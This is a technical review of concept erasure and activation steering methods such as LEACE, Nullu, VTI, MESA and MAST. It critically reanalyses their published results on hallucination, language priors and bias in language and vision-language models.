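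| Add (2, 0) to the second class only | (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 2 | yes | yes |
| Shift each class to the overall mean | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | 1 | yes | yes |

The last row is a variant that Belrose and colleagues call Oracle LEACE. It makes the smallest change of any edit that guards the label, but it needs the correct label for every new state.

### Why hiding the label may be the wrong goal

LEACE needs a label for the concept it erases, and the language prior has no ready-made one. The obvious candidates are whether the model had the image (blind or sighted) and whether a caption was true or hallucinated. It isn't clear that either should be erased from the model's representations.

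Singh and colleagues point out that a model that can no longer distinguish toxic text from harmless text will not necessarily write harmless text, and could even become more toxic. The same applies to hallucination. LEACE keeps the overall mean and moves the means of both classes onto it. If half the examples are hallucinated, as in a set of caption pairs, accurate and hallucinated states move equally far towards each other on average. Gaintseva and colleagues also derive an edit that reverses the covariance with the label instead of cancelling it, but this would swap the two class means and turn accurate states into hallucinated ones. They designed MidSteer partly to allow changes in one direction only.

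Erasing the blind/sighted label could have the opposite of the intended effect. In normal use every question comes with its picture, so every state belongs to the sighted class. An eraser fitted on equal numbers of blind and sighted states would move the average sighted state halfway towards the average blind one, whereas VCD and most steering methods push in the other direction. Differences between pictures would partly survive, but the model would lose what pictures contribute on average.

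Even a harmless erasure may not change any answers. Ignoring normalisation, the model's preference for "yellow" over "blue" is a score $g^{\top}h$, where $h$ is the last hidden state and $g$ is the difference between the two words' rows in the unembedding matrix. Guardedness makes the *average* score the same in both classes. With $g = (1, 1)$ in the worked example, the class averages go from 1 and −1 to 0 and 0. But the score for the state $(2, 2)$ only falls from 4 to 3, so the answer is still "yellow".

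A strong prior is the worst case. Suppose the model favors "yellow" just as strongly, on average, with the image as without it. Then the average score is the same for both classes, so $g^{\top}d = 0$. LEACE only subtracts multiples of $d$, so it leaves every state's score unchanged. Projecting out the blind/sighted mean difference has the same limitation. Both edits can affect a preference at the last layer only to the extent that the image already does.

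This argument doesn't apply to edits at an earlier layer, but later layers may then make the label recoverable again. If an edit changes only the last token, the next layer's attention can draw on other tokens that still carry the information. Erasing at every layer is difficult because each edit changes the distribution of states in later layers. Belrose and colleagues warn that erasers fitted separately on the unedited model may therefore fail. Their procedure, concept scrubbing, fits and applies an eraser at each layer in order, so that each eraser is fitted to states that reflect the earlier edits.

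### What erasure changed in practice

None of these erasure studies applies LEACE to a language prior, so the evidence comes from other concepts. A direct test would take fairly little compute. One could fit LEACE to Nullu's caption pairs, erase the true/hallucinated label, and compare the number of hallucinations with the numbers from using Nullu and from erasing a random direction.

The clearest effects come from erasing grammatical properties. Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property by erasing it and measuring how much worse the model gets. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, erased three grammatical properties from BERT and compared each method with removing the same number of random directions. They measured BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.1% before any edit.

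| Edit | Syntactic dependencies | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| Random directions, as many as for mean projection | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| Random directions, as many as for INLP | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than removing random directions, so its effect cannot be attributed to the loss of the property. Mean projection and LEACE pass this control. Both reduced a classifier's accuracy on syntactic dependencies to 14.3%, but BERT lost 14.6 points of word accuracy with mean projection and 7.3 with LEACE. If both methods removed the same information about dependencies, about half of the loss from mean projection came from other changes it made. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues nonetheless call the two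 methods' results comparable and suggest trying mean projection first because it is simpler.

Results from concept scrubbing, in which Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of seven text models, support the same conclusion. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, LEACE raised the model's average uncertainty about the text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while an orthogonal method that is the same as mean projection for two classes raised it to 3.24. Erasing random subspaces of equal size had no effect. LEACE thus looks more useful for measuring how much a model relies on a concept than for correcting that reliance, which a cruder eraser like the orthogonal method would have overstated.

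Two 2026 studies examine language identity, such as whether a text is in French or German, rather than the language prior. They are still instructive because both started with information that a linear classifier could read almost perfectly.

Han, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, studied two encoders that match captions to images and do far worse in languages such as Swahili than in English. A classifier could tell a caption's language from its final embedding with more than 99% accuracy. One might suspect that this signal crowds out the caption's meaning. LEACE brought the classifier down to 3–5%, where chance is 7.7%, but the retrieval scores hardly moved:

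| Share of images matched to the right caption | MetaCLIP-2, low-resource languages | SigLIP-2, low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 44.1% | 21.7% |
| Language erased with LEACE | 43.0% | 21.6% |
| Twelve random directions removed | 43.6% | 21.8% |

Han and colleagues then found an edit that worked. Three blocks before the end of the encoder's main stack, they replaced the hidden state that summarises a caption with the state for the English version of the same caption. Accuracy for Swahili in MetaCLIP-2 rose from 22.1% to 69.1%. Using the state from a random English caption lowered accuracy, so the gain came from the caption's content rather than from the state being English. The problem arose earlier in the network, and erasing a label from the output could not fix it.

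This null result is limited to text encoders, which don't generate answers, and to applying LEACE to their output. Still, it is a good example of a bias that is easy to read and erase but apparently doesn't cause the errors. The classifiers that SHARP and Activation Steering Decoding trained to recognise hallucination may likewise detect something that doesn't cause it.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) compared ways of estimating and removing a language subspace in four text models that solve maths problems in eleven languages. They estimated each subspace on one problem set, MATH, projected it out of the states for another, MGSM, and trained new classifiers on the edited states. These classifiers still identified the language with more than 99.7% accuracy in every setting.

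This seems to contradict the theory, because one of their subspaces is built from the eleven languages' average states. At rank ten it contains every difference between those averages, so projecting it out would guard the label on MATH. The averages on MGSM are evidently slightly different, and the small difference that remains after projection is enough for a new classifier to predict the label. Methods for reducing hallucination face the same risk, since many estimate a direction from COCO captions and apply it to other images and questions.

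The old classifiers, trained before the edit, did much worse. In three of the four models, their accuracy fell to between 24 and 36% when Punglia and colleagues removed the ten directions based on language averages. But removing ten high-variance directions chosen without language labels lowered accuracy to a similar level. An old classifier's failure is therefore poor evidence that the information is gone or that the edit was specific to the concept.

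Accuracy alone was also a misleading measure of how the edits affected behaviour. Punglia and colleagues tried 37 configurations on Qwen2.5-7B, including oblique edits modelled on LEACE. The most accurate one raised the share of correct answers from 62.8 to 65.8%, but the model then answered in the wrong language about a fifth of the time. The share of answers that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6 to 53.8%. Only three configurations raised that joint score. The best of them was the simplest, an orthogonal projection of a single direction, which gained 1.6 points. The researchers chose and scored it on the same questions, so the true gain may be smaller.

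### Demographic bias: less readable, but how much less biased?

Zero-shot classification and retrieval with models like CLIP are closer to multimodal use. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced subspace projection debiasing (SPD), which projects out directions found by INLP and adds a fixed neutral value back along them. They measured how well a new linear classifier could predict three attributes of people from the edited image embeddings.

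| Attribute (chance level) | Unedited | 1 direction removed | 5 removed | 10 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (50%) | 94.7% | 92.9% | 67.7% | 59.3% |
| Race (14.3%) | 71.4% | 71.5% | 27.5% | 19.1% |
| Age (11.1%) | 60.2% | 60.2% | 30.0% | 29.6% |

Zhao and colleagues infer that such information is spread over several directions, but this doesn't follow for gender. They label gender as binary, so projecting out one direction, the mean difference, would be enough to guard it on the data used for fitting. INLP's first direction is generally a different one, as in the worked example. Race has seven categories and would normally need six directions, so removing only one was bound to fall short. Their baselines did not include LEACE. Removing more directions also removed more of the other information. Projecting out ten directions for race lowered a classifier's accuracy on gender from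 94.7% to 68.3%.

The gain in fairness depended on the task. Removing five directions from the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP reduced the gap between demographic groups in how often the model predicts each occupation by only 14%, from 11.6 to 9.9. In image retrieval, the imbalance between groups fell by 59%, though both scores have large standard deviations. Classification accuracy dropped by less than a point.

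Even perfect guardedness may have only a modest effect on classification. It ensures that every linear score has the same average in each group. But choosing the occupation with the highest score is not a linear operation, so the groups can still receive different predictions.

Belrose and colleagues saw something similar when they erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. They trained a classifier to predict a person's profession and measured how far its hit rate differed between men and women. Erasure lowered this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they retrained the profession classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose again to 0.158, although no linear classifier could recover gender. The first result is the closer parallel to erasure in a vision-language model, because the model's later layers are fixed. The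 second would matter if a developer fine-tuned the model after erasure.

### What a nonlinear network can still read

The layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they may be able to use information that LEACE leaves behind. Suppose one class has the states 1 and −1, equally often, and the other has only the state 0. The class means are equal, so LEACE leaves the states unchanged. But the absolute value distinguishes the classes, and a network layer can compute it with two units, so a linear classifier could read the label again in the next layer.

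Much information can survive this way. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) erased sycophancy, gender and safety from the middle layers of 13 language models. After LEACE, a small neural network still predicted the concept 18 to 19 points more accurately than the majority guess, averaged over the 39 pairs of model and concept. For sycophancy, however, linear erasure was already sufficient.

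Their best method, MANCE++, starts with LEACE and then removes the largest difference in covariance between the classes. Next, it trains a nonlinear classifier and moves each state in small steps that make the concept harder to predict. Steps are limited to directions in which similar, unedited states vary. The leftover accuracy fell to 1.6 points with a limit of one point on the accuracy lost for a second concept, and to about zero with a limit of three. Without the restriction on directions, the leftover was 6 to 10 points, and the edit exceeded the limit more often. This gives some support to MGAP's idea that edits do less harm if they stay near the states a model normally produces.

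However, MANCE++ is much less convenient than LEACE. It took about eight minutes in a test where LEACE took seconds, and it has to look up each state's neighbours again at every step. LEACE reduces to one matrix and one vector, which a developer can often merge into the model's weights.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, offer a guarantee that also covers nonlinear classifiers, but under demanding conditions. They train an encoder to compress a state into a code and a decoder to rebuild the state from the code and the label, while penalizing statistical dependence between the code and the label. If the reconstruction is perfect and the dependence is zero, the code contains everything about the state except the concept. The proof also assumes that the concept is independent of all other content. Hallucination violates this assumption,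 because a model invents some objects, such as dining tables, far more often than others. Simai and colleagues report that small violations did only small harm in a simulation.

On the biographies, their method reduced the accuracy of gender prediction from BERT's states to about 56%, roughly chance, and kept profession accuracy at about 74%, compared with 61% for the strongest earlier method at the same level of erasure. The advantage almost disappeared when they used the decoder for steering, by rebuilding each state with the label "non-toxic" in place of "toxic". At a similar closeness to the topic, this lowered the average toxicity of Qwen2.5-7B's continuations from 0.163 to 0.074, compared with 0.076 for adding a fixed vector and 0.078 for the covariance-matching edit of Singh and colleagues. The nonlinear method also produced slightly more fluent text.

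## One direction, several, or different ones for each input?

Nullu removes four directions from LLaVA-1.5, MPD may remove more than a thousand, and VTI adds a single vector at each layer, yet all three lower CHAIR_S. A better score is therefore weak evidence of how many dimensions the underlying tendency occupies. Researchers mostly set the rank by trying a few values and keeping the best, and much of the evidence about the number of dimensions comes from these trials.

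### Varying the rank

In one such trial, the rank hardly mattered. MESA, a steering method from *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, computes its vector by perturbing the image tokens. On 1,000 images, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S was 48.8 without steering, and 31.0, 30.8, 31.6, 30.1 and 31.2 with one to five principal directions. Rank 4 did best, but it beat rank 1 by only nine captions, and the scores show no trend with rank.

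This trial can't show much about the effect of rank. MESA's formula adds the same vector to every hidden state, and a fixed combination of four directions is still one vector. Changing the rank therefore changes only the line along which all the states move. The same is true of VTI if it adds a fixed combination of its principal directions. VTI's results with one and three directions were identical.

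Projection is a better test, because it removes a different amount from each state along each direction. Dastmalchi and colleagues tried ranks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 for CIPHER on LLaVA-1.5, and rank 8 gave the fewest hallucinations and the highest BLEU. The best rank was 64 for MiniGPT-4 and 32 for mPLUG-Owl2. Yang and colleagues had earlier chosen rank 8 for Nullu on MiniGPT-4, so the model alone can't determine the best rank. It also depends on the contrast (altered images or altered captions) and on whether the edit acts on hidden states or on weights.

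The best rank for an edit does not have to match the rank of the mechanism. If hallucination used 64 directions but most of them also carried useful information, removing only four might give the best score. Removing more directions than hallucination uses might also help, by making the model more cautious.

Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, report a rank sweep for a related problem. They study answers that flip when an image changes slightly, for instance through a different exposure or a smudge on the lens, which need not involve a language prior. Their method, Flip-Direction Steering, has three steps:

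1. Collect pairs of original and altered images for which the model gives different answers, and subtract the hidden states at the last token of the prompt.
2. Apply an uncentred SVD to the differences and keep the top eight directions.
3. While the model writes, shrink or remove the state's component in that subspace, but only at steps where the two most likely next tokens have similar probabilities.

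The score is the harmonic mean of three percentages: how often the model keeps its original answer on unaltered images, how often it keeps that answer on altered images that caused no flip, and how often it recovers that answer on altered images that did cause one. The score measures stability, not accuracy, because the original answer may be wrong.

| Model and disturbance | Rank 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
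|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, exposure | 71.0 | 74.3 | 78.3 | 73.2 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, lens smudge | 82.2 | 79.6 | 82.5 | 79.1 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, rotation | 65.4 | 64.7 | 70.7 | 63.7 | 69.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, exposure | 59.2 | 58.6 | 61.6 | 59.2 | 60.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B, lens smudge | 77.1 | 70.4 | 73.6 | 71.4 | 70.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B, rotation | 65.1 | 64.2 | 64.2 | 65.4 | 64.5 |

Rank 8 has the best score in four of the six rows, but Jung and colleagues gave it an advantage by choosing each row's layer and strength with the rank set to 8 and using the same settings for the other ranks. For smudged lenses, the best rank is 8 in Qwen3-VL and 2 in Gemma 3. Scores also vary erratically between neighbouring ranks, as in the second row. Jung and colleagues warn that two computations of the same subspace can agree to one part in a million and still give scores several points apart,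 because a tiny change can decide which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Many of the differences in the table could be due to this effect.

The singular values don't give a natural cut-off either. For 255 smudged-lens pairs in Qwen3-VL, the top direction accounted for 16 to 21% of the squared length of the differences, the top eight for about half, and the top sixteen for 59 to 66%. In random data of the same size, the top eight would account for under 5%, so the differences clearly share some structure, but the singular values fall gradually. How far a state lay in the subspace barely correlated with whether the edit restored the original answer.

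### Why a successful edit does not settle the rank

A mechanism can use two dimensions even when one direction is enough to steer it and to erase its label. Suppose a model says "yes" only if it detects an activity and connects it to the right people, and each check has its own axis. It answers "yes" when both coordinates are positive, so $(1, 1)$ leads to "yes", while $(1, -1)$, $(-1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ lead to "no".

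| Intervention | Directions used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add (2, 2) to every state | 1 | every answer becomes "yes" |
| Project out (1, 1) | 1 | both class means become (0, 0), and every answer becomes "no" |
| Exchange one component between the "yes" state and a "no" state | 1 | no single direction works for every pair |
| Exchange both components | 2 | the answers always change places |

If the exchange in the third row uses a single direction $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, each "no" state receives the component that $(1, 1)$ has along it. The state $(1, -1)$ then becomes a "yes" only if $\sin^2\theta > 1/2$, and $(-1, 1)$ only if $\cos^2\theta > 1/2$. These conditions can't both hold, so the exchange needs two dimensions. The first two interventions succeed with one dimension because they push every answer the same way, so they don't have to reproduce the distinction that the model itself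 makes.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply all three kinds of test to one concept, whether an answer is factually correct. They studied 11 text-only models with up to 14 billion parameters, so their results don't carry over directly to images or to the language prior.

Cho and colleagues changed the rate of hallucinated answers by 9.1 points by steering along their correctness direction. The abstract gives this figure for six models, but the introduction gives it for Qwen2-7B alone. This is evidence that the direction can influence answers, but any number of other directions might too. After erasure, a classifier recognised correct answers no better than chance. Cho and colleagues take this to mean that the subspace is necessary, but removing one suitable direction can hide a two-class label from linear classifiers without removing everything the model uses.

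Of Cho and colleagues' tests, only the third, distributed alignment search, gives an upper limit on the rank. It learns a rotation of the hidden space that gathers the relevant information into $k$ coordinates, then swaps those coordinates between a correct and an incorrect example. If the prediction changes with them, $k$ dimensions are enough to carry the distinction. They found that at most five dimensions were needed. This limit is for the examples tested, and the result needs to be checked on new pairs because the rotation is trained to produce the effect.

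The number of dimensions useful for *reading* correctness is a separate quantity. Cho and colleagues measured it by training classifiers on supervised subspaces of increasing size and scoring them by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one. Every model did best with two to eight dimensions. GPT-2's AUC fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32, because the extra directions mostly added noise for a classifier with limited training data. With more labelled examples, the best number might be higher for the same model.

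A similar exchange test for the language prior could use the reworded captions of Fang and colleagues, which keep the picture the same but favour the wrong word less strongly. One would run the model on both wordings, exchange $k$ coordinates of the state from which it predicts the missing word, and find the smallest $k$ that swaps the predictions on captions not used in the search. Random subspaces of the same size would be the control. None of the rank sweeps on vision-language models includes such a test.

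The correctness direction also varied between datasets. A classifier trained on one dataset had AUCs of only 0.39 to 0.66 on another, where 0.5 is chance. Training on several datasets together raised the AUCs to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. The five dimensions chosen for one kind of question may therefore be the wrong ones for another.

### MAST: steering by the nearest examples

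If different inputs need different corrections, an edit can use a different direction for each. For example, when half of all errors lie along one axis and half along another, an input-dependent edit can correct each error along its own axis and leave the other unchanged, whereas a fixed projection removes both. However, the input-dependent edit will sometimes use the wrong axis.

VCD already adapts its vector to the input, but it needs a second run of the model. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *MAST*, avoid this by storing a set of directions in advance:

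1. For each of 128 example questions per task, run the model once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one. Average the hidden states over the answer's tokens and subtract, which gives a difference $\delta_i$. Store separately the state of the last prompt token, before any answer, as the question's context.
2. Within each task, sort the contexts into five clusters and pick the most central real example in each, called the medoid.
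3. Centre the differences within each cluster, apply an SVD and keep the top eight directions as the columns of $B_c$. Use them to smooth the medoid's difference $\delta_m$, where $\bar\delta_c$ is the cluster's mean:

$$\hat\delta_c = \bar\delta_c + B_c B_c^{\top}(\delta_m - \bar\delta_c)$$

4. For a new question, find the three medoids with the most similar contexts, mix each one's raw and smoothed differences, and add the weighted average of the three results to the hidden states at one layer.

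Choosing and combining the vectors takes less than a microsecond per question, and the stored set occupies about one megabyte.

Chen and colleagues tested this on CV-Bench, whose four tasks cover spatial relations, counting, the distance between objects, and depth. In LLaVA-1.5, the directions of a task's five medoids were almost perpendicular for distance and depth, with average cosine similarities of 0.030 and 0.055. The averages were higher for spatial relations (0.223) and counting (0.356). Chen and colleagues conclude that a single mean represents none of the clusters properly.

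However, each medoid is a single example, and two questions from the same cluster might have differences that are just as dissimilar. Comparing similarity within clusters to similarity across them would settle this, but that comparison is missing. The clusters are also loose, scoring around 2 on the Davies-Bouldin index, which divides the combined spread of two neighbouring clusters by the distance between their centres. Still, the contexts do contain information about the task, since the nearest medoid belonged to the right task for 77% of test questions, compared with 25% by chance.

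The gains on LLaVA-1.5 are large. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four tasks. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds the mean difference. MAST-PR is an extension that also estimates which task a question belongs to.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50.94% | 77.40% |
| Random vector of matched length | 52.34% | 77.05% |
| Mean difference (CAA) | 49.72% | 77.39% |
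| RepE | 50.92% | 77.60% |
| MAST | 68.00% | 80.84% |
| MAST-PR | 76.09% | 82.29% |

On LLaVA-1.5, CAA and RepE did worse than a random vector. Chen and colleagues tuned CAA's strength on validation questions, so a poor choice of strength doesn't fully explain its failure. But they chose the layer by comparing MAST's gains across layers, which favours MAST. CAA also averages over all four tasks, while MAST builds separate directions for each task. A fairer baseline would use a separate CAA mean for each task, selected by the same routing as in MAST.

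The improvement was much smaller on POPE, the test most closely related to the language prior. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the adversarial questions rose from 78.5% to 79.1%, while CAA and RepE lowered it slightly. The scores imply that the model answered "yes" to 30.5% of questions about absent objects, down from 31.9%, with almost no change for objects that were present. This is an improvement, but ACT, another method that routes inputs to clusters, did almost as well, with 79.0% accuracy.

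### What produces MAST's gains?

The local subspaces contribute almost nothing to the basic method. When Chen and colleagues left them out, the average fell only from 68.0 to 67.7%. On the validation questions, accuracy stayed between 67.0 and 68.4% for every rank from 1 to 4,096 and was identical from rank 32 upwards. This plateau would be expected if the subspaces already covered every dimension of their clusters by rank 32. The clusters contain about 26 examples each on average, so their centred differences span only about 25 dimensions. Once $B_c$ includes all of them, the formula for $\hat\delta_c$ returns $\delta_m$ unchanged, so the best result in this sweep came from versions that did no smoothing.

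The small clusters also weaken the claim that the steering signal has a low rank. Chen and colleagues report that 17 directions account for at least 90% of the variance in every cluster, and they compare this with the 4,096 entries in the hidden state. But clusters this small can vary in only about 25 directions, so 17 is not especially few.

Routing seems to matter far more. Replacing the five medoids per task with one lowered accuracy to 39.5%, which is worse than no steering. But several clusters within a task are probably less necessary than this drop suggests. With one medoid per task, there are only four in total, so if the method still picks three, at least two must come from the wrong tasks. In the validation sweep, where it did pick three, accuracy rose from 35.9% with one medoid per task to 51.1% with two and 62.7% with four, as more medoids from the right task became available.

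It is less clear what the routed vectors do. In the distance questions, the model must choose which of two objects is nearer to a third, so guessing would score about 50%. Yet LLaVA-1.5 scored 23.3% without steering and 39.6% with MAST. Scores this far below chance suggest that many answers were in the wrong format or followed a systematic bias. On the depth questions, MAST raised accuracy from 73.3% to 99.6%, which is surprisingly high for an older model.

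One possible explanation is the answer letters. Chen and colleagues score replies by the letter of the chosen option. If the example answers were letters too, the difference for a question whose correct answer is A would include a push from B towards A. MAST could then work like a nearest-neighbour classifier, finding a stored question with a similar context and pushing the model towards that question's letter. Accuracy on spatial relations did reach 98.5% with only the nearest medoid and 100% with 64 medoids per task, while accuracy on distance fell to 26.7% and 20.8% respectively. This is a conjecture, but shuffling the order of the options would be an easy way to test it.

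MAST also needs more supervision than most competing methods, since its examples come with task labels and correct answers. Chen and colleagues tried to do without the answers. They gave the model each example question twice, once with an instruction to ground its answer in the image and once with an instruction to ignore the image, and used the difference between the two states. This contrast is much closer to the language prior than one between right and wrong answers, but using it lowered average accuracy on the validation questions from 47.3% to 22.0%. They tested only one pair of instructions, with settings chosen for the original method, so the idea may still work in another form. So far, though, the benefit depends on knowing the answers to similar questions.

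The extension, MAST-PR, provides better evidence for a structured subspace. For each task, Chen and colleagues searched the validation questions for one of the eight local directions to amplify and for the best weight. They then compared different sets of directions, using the true task labels to make the choice:

| Source of the directions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random directions | 68.2% |
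| Raw differences from the cluster | 75.0% |
| SVD over all clusters together | 77.7% |
| SVD within each cluster | 84.1% |

Every row used the same search, so trying many options does not by itself explain the advantage over random directions. In LLaVA-1.5, the second direction helped most for distance, the fifth for counting and the sixth for spatial relations. The directions that account for the most variance were therefore not the most useful for steering, which is another reason not to infer a mechanism's rank from singular values.

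Choosing the wrong direction can greatly reduce accuracy. The task classifier often mistook depth questions for distance questions, and accuracy on depth fell from 99.6% with MAST to 90.4% with MAST-PR. When Chen and colleagues deliberately applied the distance weights to every depth question, accuracy fell to 12.1%.

### A separate subspace for each input

*Beyond Global Editing*, from August 2026, adapts projection, rather than steering, to the input. Like Nullu, it starts from pairs of true and false captions, but its false captions also contain wrong colours, shapes, counts and spatial relations. It averages each pair's difference over several layers, clusters the differences with K-means, and computes an SVD within each cluster. Each of the resulting subspaces $V_1, \dots, V_K$ is meant to represent one type of hallucination.

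For a new input, the method runs the model with the original image and with a partly masked copy. It projects the difference between the two states onto each subspace and gives more weight to those where the projection is longer. In its simplest form, such an edit is

$$h_{\mathrm{new}} = h - \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k V_k V_k^{\top} h$$

Suppose there are two subspaces, one along each axis, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The state $(5, 5)$ then becomes $(1, 4)$, whereas a global projection that removes both subspaces would leave $(0, 0)$. The paper reports consistent improvements across several models and benchmarks.

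The weighting rule could also suppress good evidence. Masking part of a picture both removes real objects and prompts the model to invent others, and the length of a projection doesn't distinguish between these effects. Hiding a real dining table may therefore give the subspace for invented objects a high weight, and the edit would then weaken the model's evidence for the table. Averaging the differences over layers is also risky, because one set of directions must then fit layers that may represent the same error differently. Giving each input the weights computed for a different input would show how much of the benefit comes from adapting to the input and how much comes from a gentler projection with more directions.

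## Do these methods remove the language prior or something else?

An edit can lower a hallucination score without making the model rely less on its language prior, by shortening captions, changing their vocabulary, or shifting the balance of "yes" and "no" answers. In April 2026, *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* checked VTI and Nullu for such side effects on LLaVA-1.5, using 1,000 images and captions of up to 512 tokens. It found a different side effect in each method.

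### Shorter captions

VTI lowered CHAIR_S from 48.8 to 40.7, but the average length of a caption also fell, from 98.7 to 80.3. To find out why, the researchers gave the steered and unsteered models the same text to continue, and measured at each step how far the end-of-text token was behind the best alternative:

$$m_t = \max_{y \neq \mathrm{end}} z_t(y) - z_t(\mathrm{end})$$

This margin was consistently smaller with VTI, so the steered model was more likely to stop. Both models were given the same text, so the difference must come from the steering rather than from what the captions had already covered. A possible cause is that VTI takes its text vector from the last tokens of true and false captions. If one kind of caption tends to sound more finished, the vector will include that difference.

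Shorter captions lower CHAIR_S even when each mention of an object is no more accurate. Suppose that every mention is false with probability $q$, independently of the others. A caption with $n$ mentions then has a probability of $1-(1-q)^n$ of containing at least one false object. With $q = 0.1$, that is 41% for five mentions and 34% for four, while CHAIR_I stays at 10%. If the number of mentions is proportional to the length, shortening captions from $L$ to $L'$ changes CHAIR_S from $C$ to

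$$C' = 1 - (1 - C)^{L'/L}$$

For VTI, this gives $1 - 0.512^{0.814}$, or 42.0%. Length alone would therefore account for 6.8 of the 8.1 points. The table applies the same formula to the paper's other results, including those for its own method, MESA.

| Model | Method | Average length | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_S expected from length alone | CHAIR_I | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | unedited | 98.7 | 48.8 | | 13.4 | 77.7 |
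| | VTI | 80.3 | 40.7 | 42.0 | 12.0 | 75.1 |
| | Nullu | 97.8 | 44.8 | 48.5 | 13.0 | 75.1 |
| | MESA | 93.5 | 31.0 | 47.0 | 8.6 | 75.8 |
| Qwen-VL | unedited | 82.4 | 38.7 | | 14.3 | 72.7 |
| | VTI | 70.1 | 31.4 | 34.1 | 9.3 | 72.3 |
| | Nullu | 81.0 | 34.2 | 38.2 | 10.3 | 71.8 |
| | MESA | 83.7 | 29.0 | 39.2 | 8.2 | 72.7 |

These estimates are rough. Recall fell by only 2.6 points with VTI on LLaVA-1.5, so the captions may have lost fewer objects than words, in which case length explains less. But hallucinations are more common late in a caption, so ending early removes a disproportionate share of them and can also lower CHAIR_I. A simple control would be to cut the unedited captions to the lengths of the steered ones and rescore them. On Qwen-VL, VTI seems to have done more than shorten the captions, since CHAIR_I fell by about a third.

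### Rarer words

Nullu barely changed the length of LLaVA-1.5's captions, but it changed their vocabulary. On a log-log plot of token frequency against rank, the curve was flatter with Nullu than without it, meaning the edited model used common words less and rare words more. One would expect this from an edit that removes directions decoding to words like "in" and "position".

A change in vocabulary can also affect CHAIR directly. The metric recognises only COCO's 80 object categories and a list of their synonyms, so it doesn't count a false object described with an unusual word. Nullu's small drop in recall at nearly constant length could reflect a change in vocabulary, but it could equally reflect a slightly more cautious model. The paper has no test that distinguishes the two.

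The MESA paper argues that both side effects arise because earlier methods disturb the image at random, so the difference between hidden states mixes hallucination with everything else the disturbance changes. This explanation doesn't apply to Nullu or VTI's text vector, which come from caption pairs rather than disturbed images. But caption pairs can have a similar problem, since the difference between two captions can also capture style, length and word choice.

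### How the length limit changes the verdict

Wu and colleagues tested REVIS and VTI on Qwen2.5-VL with three limits on caption length and found that VTI can increase CHAIR_S. This should never happen if VTI only shortens captions. Each cell gives CHAIR_S and then CHAIR_I.

| Limit (tokens) | Unedited | VTI | REVIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 14 / 6.4 | 9 / 3.9 | 7 / 3.4 |
| 128 | 28 / 8.2 | 24 / 6.4 | 20 / 7.4 |
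| 512 | 31 / 8.1 | 35 / 7.5 | 25 / 8.2 |

VTI looks clearly successful at 64 tokens but harmful at 512. The four extra captions with a hallucination at 512 tokens could be due to chance, since the test used only 100 images. But raising the limit from 128 to 512 tokens added eleven such captions for VTI and only three for the unedited model, while the share of false mentions stayed lower with VTI. Under the assumptions of the formula above, VTI's captions would need about a quarter more object mentions to produce both results. VTI may have lengthened this model's captions, although Wu and colleagues do not report lengths.

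Their results for LLaVA-1.5 suggest the opposite. VTI lowered CHAIR_S by 19 points while CHAIR_I barely changed, which under the same assumptions would require about 44% fewer object mentions. If VTI does shorten captions in one model and lengthen them in another, its effect on CHAIR_S depends on caption length, which has little to do with the language prior.

A low token limit makes captions more equal in length but leaves out errors that would appear later. On Qwen3-VL-8B, REVIS left CHAIR_S at 8 with a 64-token limit but lowered it from 45 to 43 with a 512-token limit. Reporting the share of false mentions for each part of the caption would remove the need to choose a limit.

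### When other teams run the same method

Yes/no questions remove the problem of length, but the results for VTI still vary greatly between teams. The table below shows two sets of results for LLaVA-1.5 on the adversarial POPE questions. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Tested by | Method | Accuracy | "Yes" when present | "Yes" when absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MESA paper | unedited | 75.6% | 89.5% | 38% |
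| | VTI | 83.4% | 78.3% | 11% |
| Wu and colleagues | unedited | 83.2% | 78.2% | 12% |
| | VTI | 81.8% | 77.3% | 14% |

VTI gains almost eight points in one test and loses more than one in the other. The steered model in the MESA paper behaves almost exactly like the unedited model in Wu and colleagues' tests. On the random questions the match is even closer, at 87.70% and 87.67% accuracy. Most of the apparent gain may therefore come from whatever made the MESA paper's baseline answer "yes" so often, perhaps the wording of the prompt. MESA itself scored 83.2% on the adversarial questions, the same as Wu and colleagues' unedited model.

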